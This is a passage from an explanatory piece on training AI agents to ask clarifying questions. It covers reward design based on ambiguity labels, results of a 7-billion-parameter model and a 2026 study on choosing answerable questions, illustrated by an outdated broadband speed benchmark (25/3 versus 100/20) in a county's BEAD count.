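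A separate reward depends on whether the request was labelled ambiguous in the training data, which teaches the model not to ask when a request is clear. The trained model, with 7 billion parameters, did better than the strongest competing method, which used a larger model, on three benchmarks covering questions about tables, passages and general knowledge. But the labels could be a weakness when a term has changed, because someone who knew only the 25/3 definition would label the county's question as clear, and training on that label would discourage the model from asking about it.

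Asking more questions doesn't always help, either. *Asking What Matters* (2026) gave agents incomplete software tasks and let them question a simulated user before starting. Performance often levelled off or fell as the number of questions rose. A model trained to choose questions that mattered to the task and that the user could answer scored 36.8 per cent, about the same as GPT-5, while asking an average of 3.0 questions, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5.

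It is especially important to ask a question the user can answer when a term is outdated. If the agent asks "Do you mean 25/3 or 100/20?", an officer who doesn't know that the benchmark changed may choose the familiar figure and confirm the mistake. She is much more likely to know whether the count is for the BEAD application, the annual report or the state form, and once she says which, the agent can look up the definition itself.
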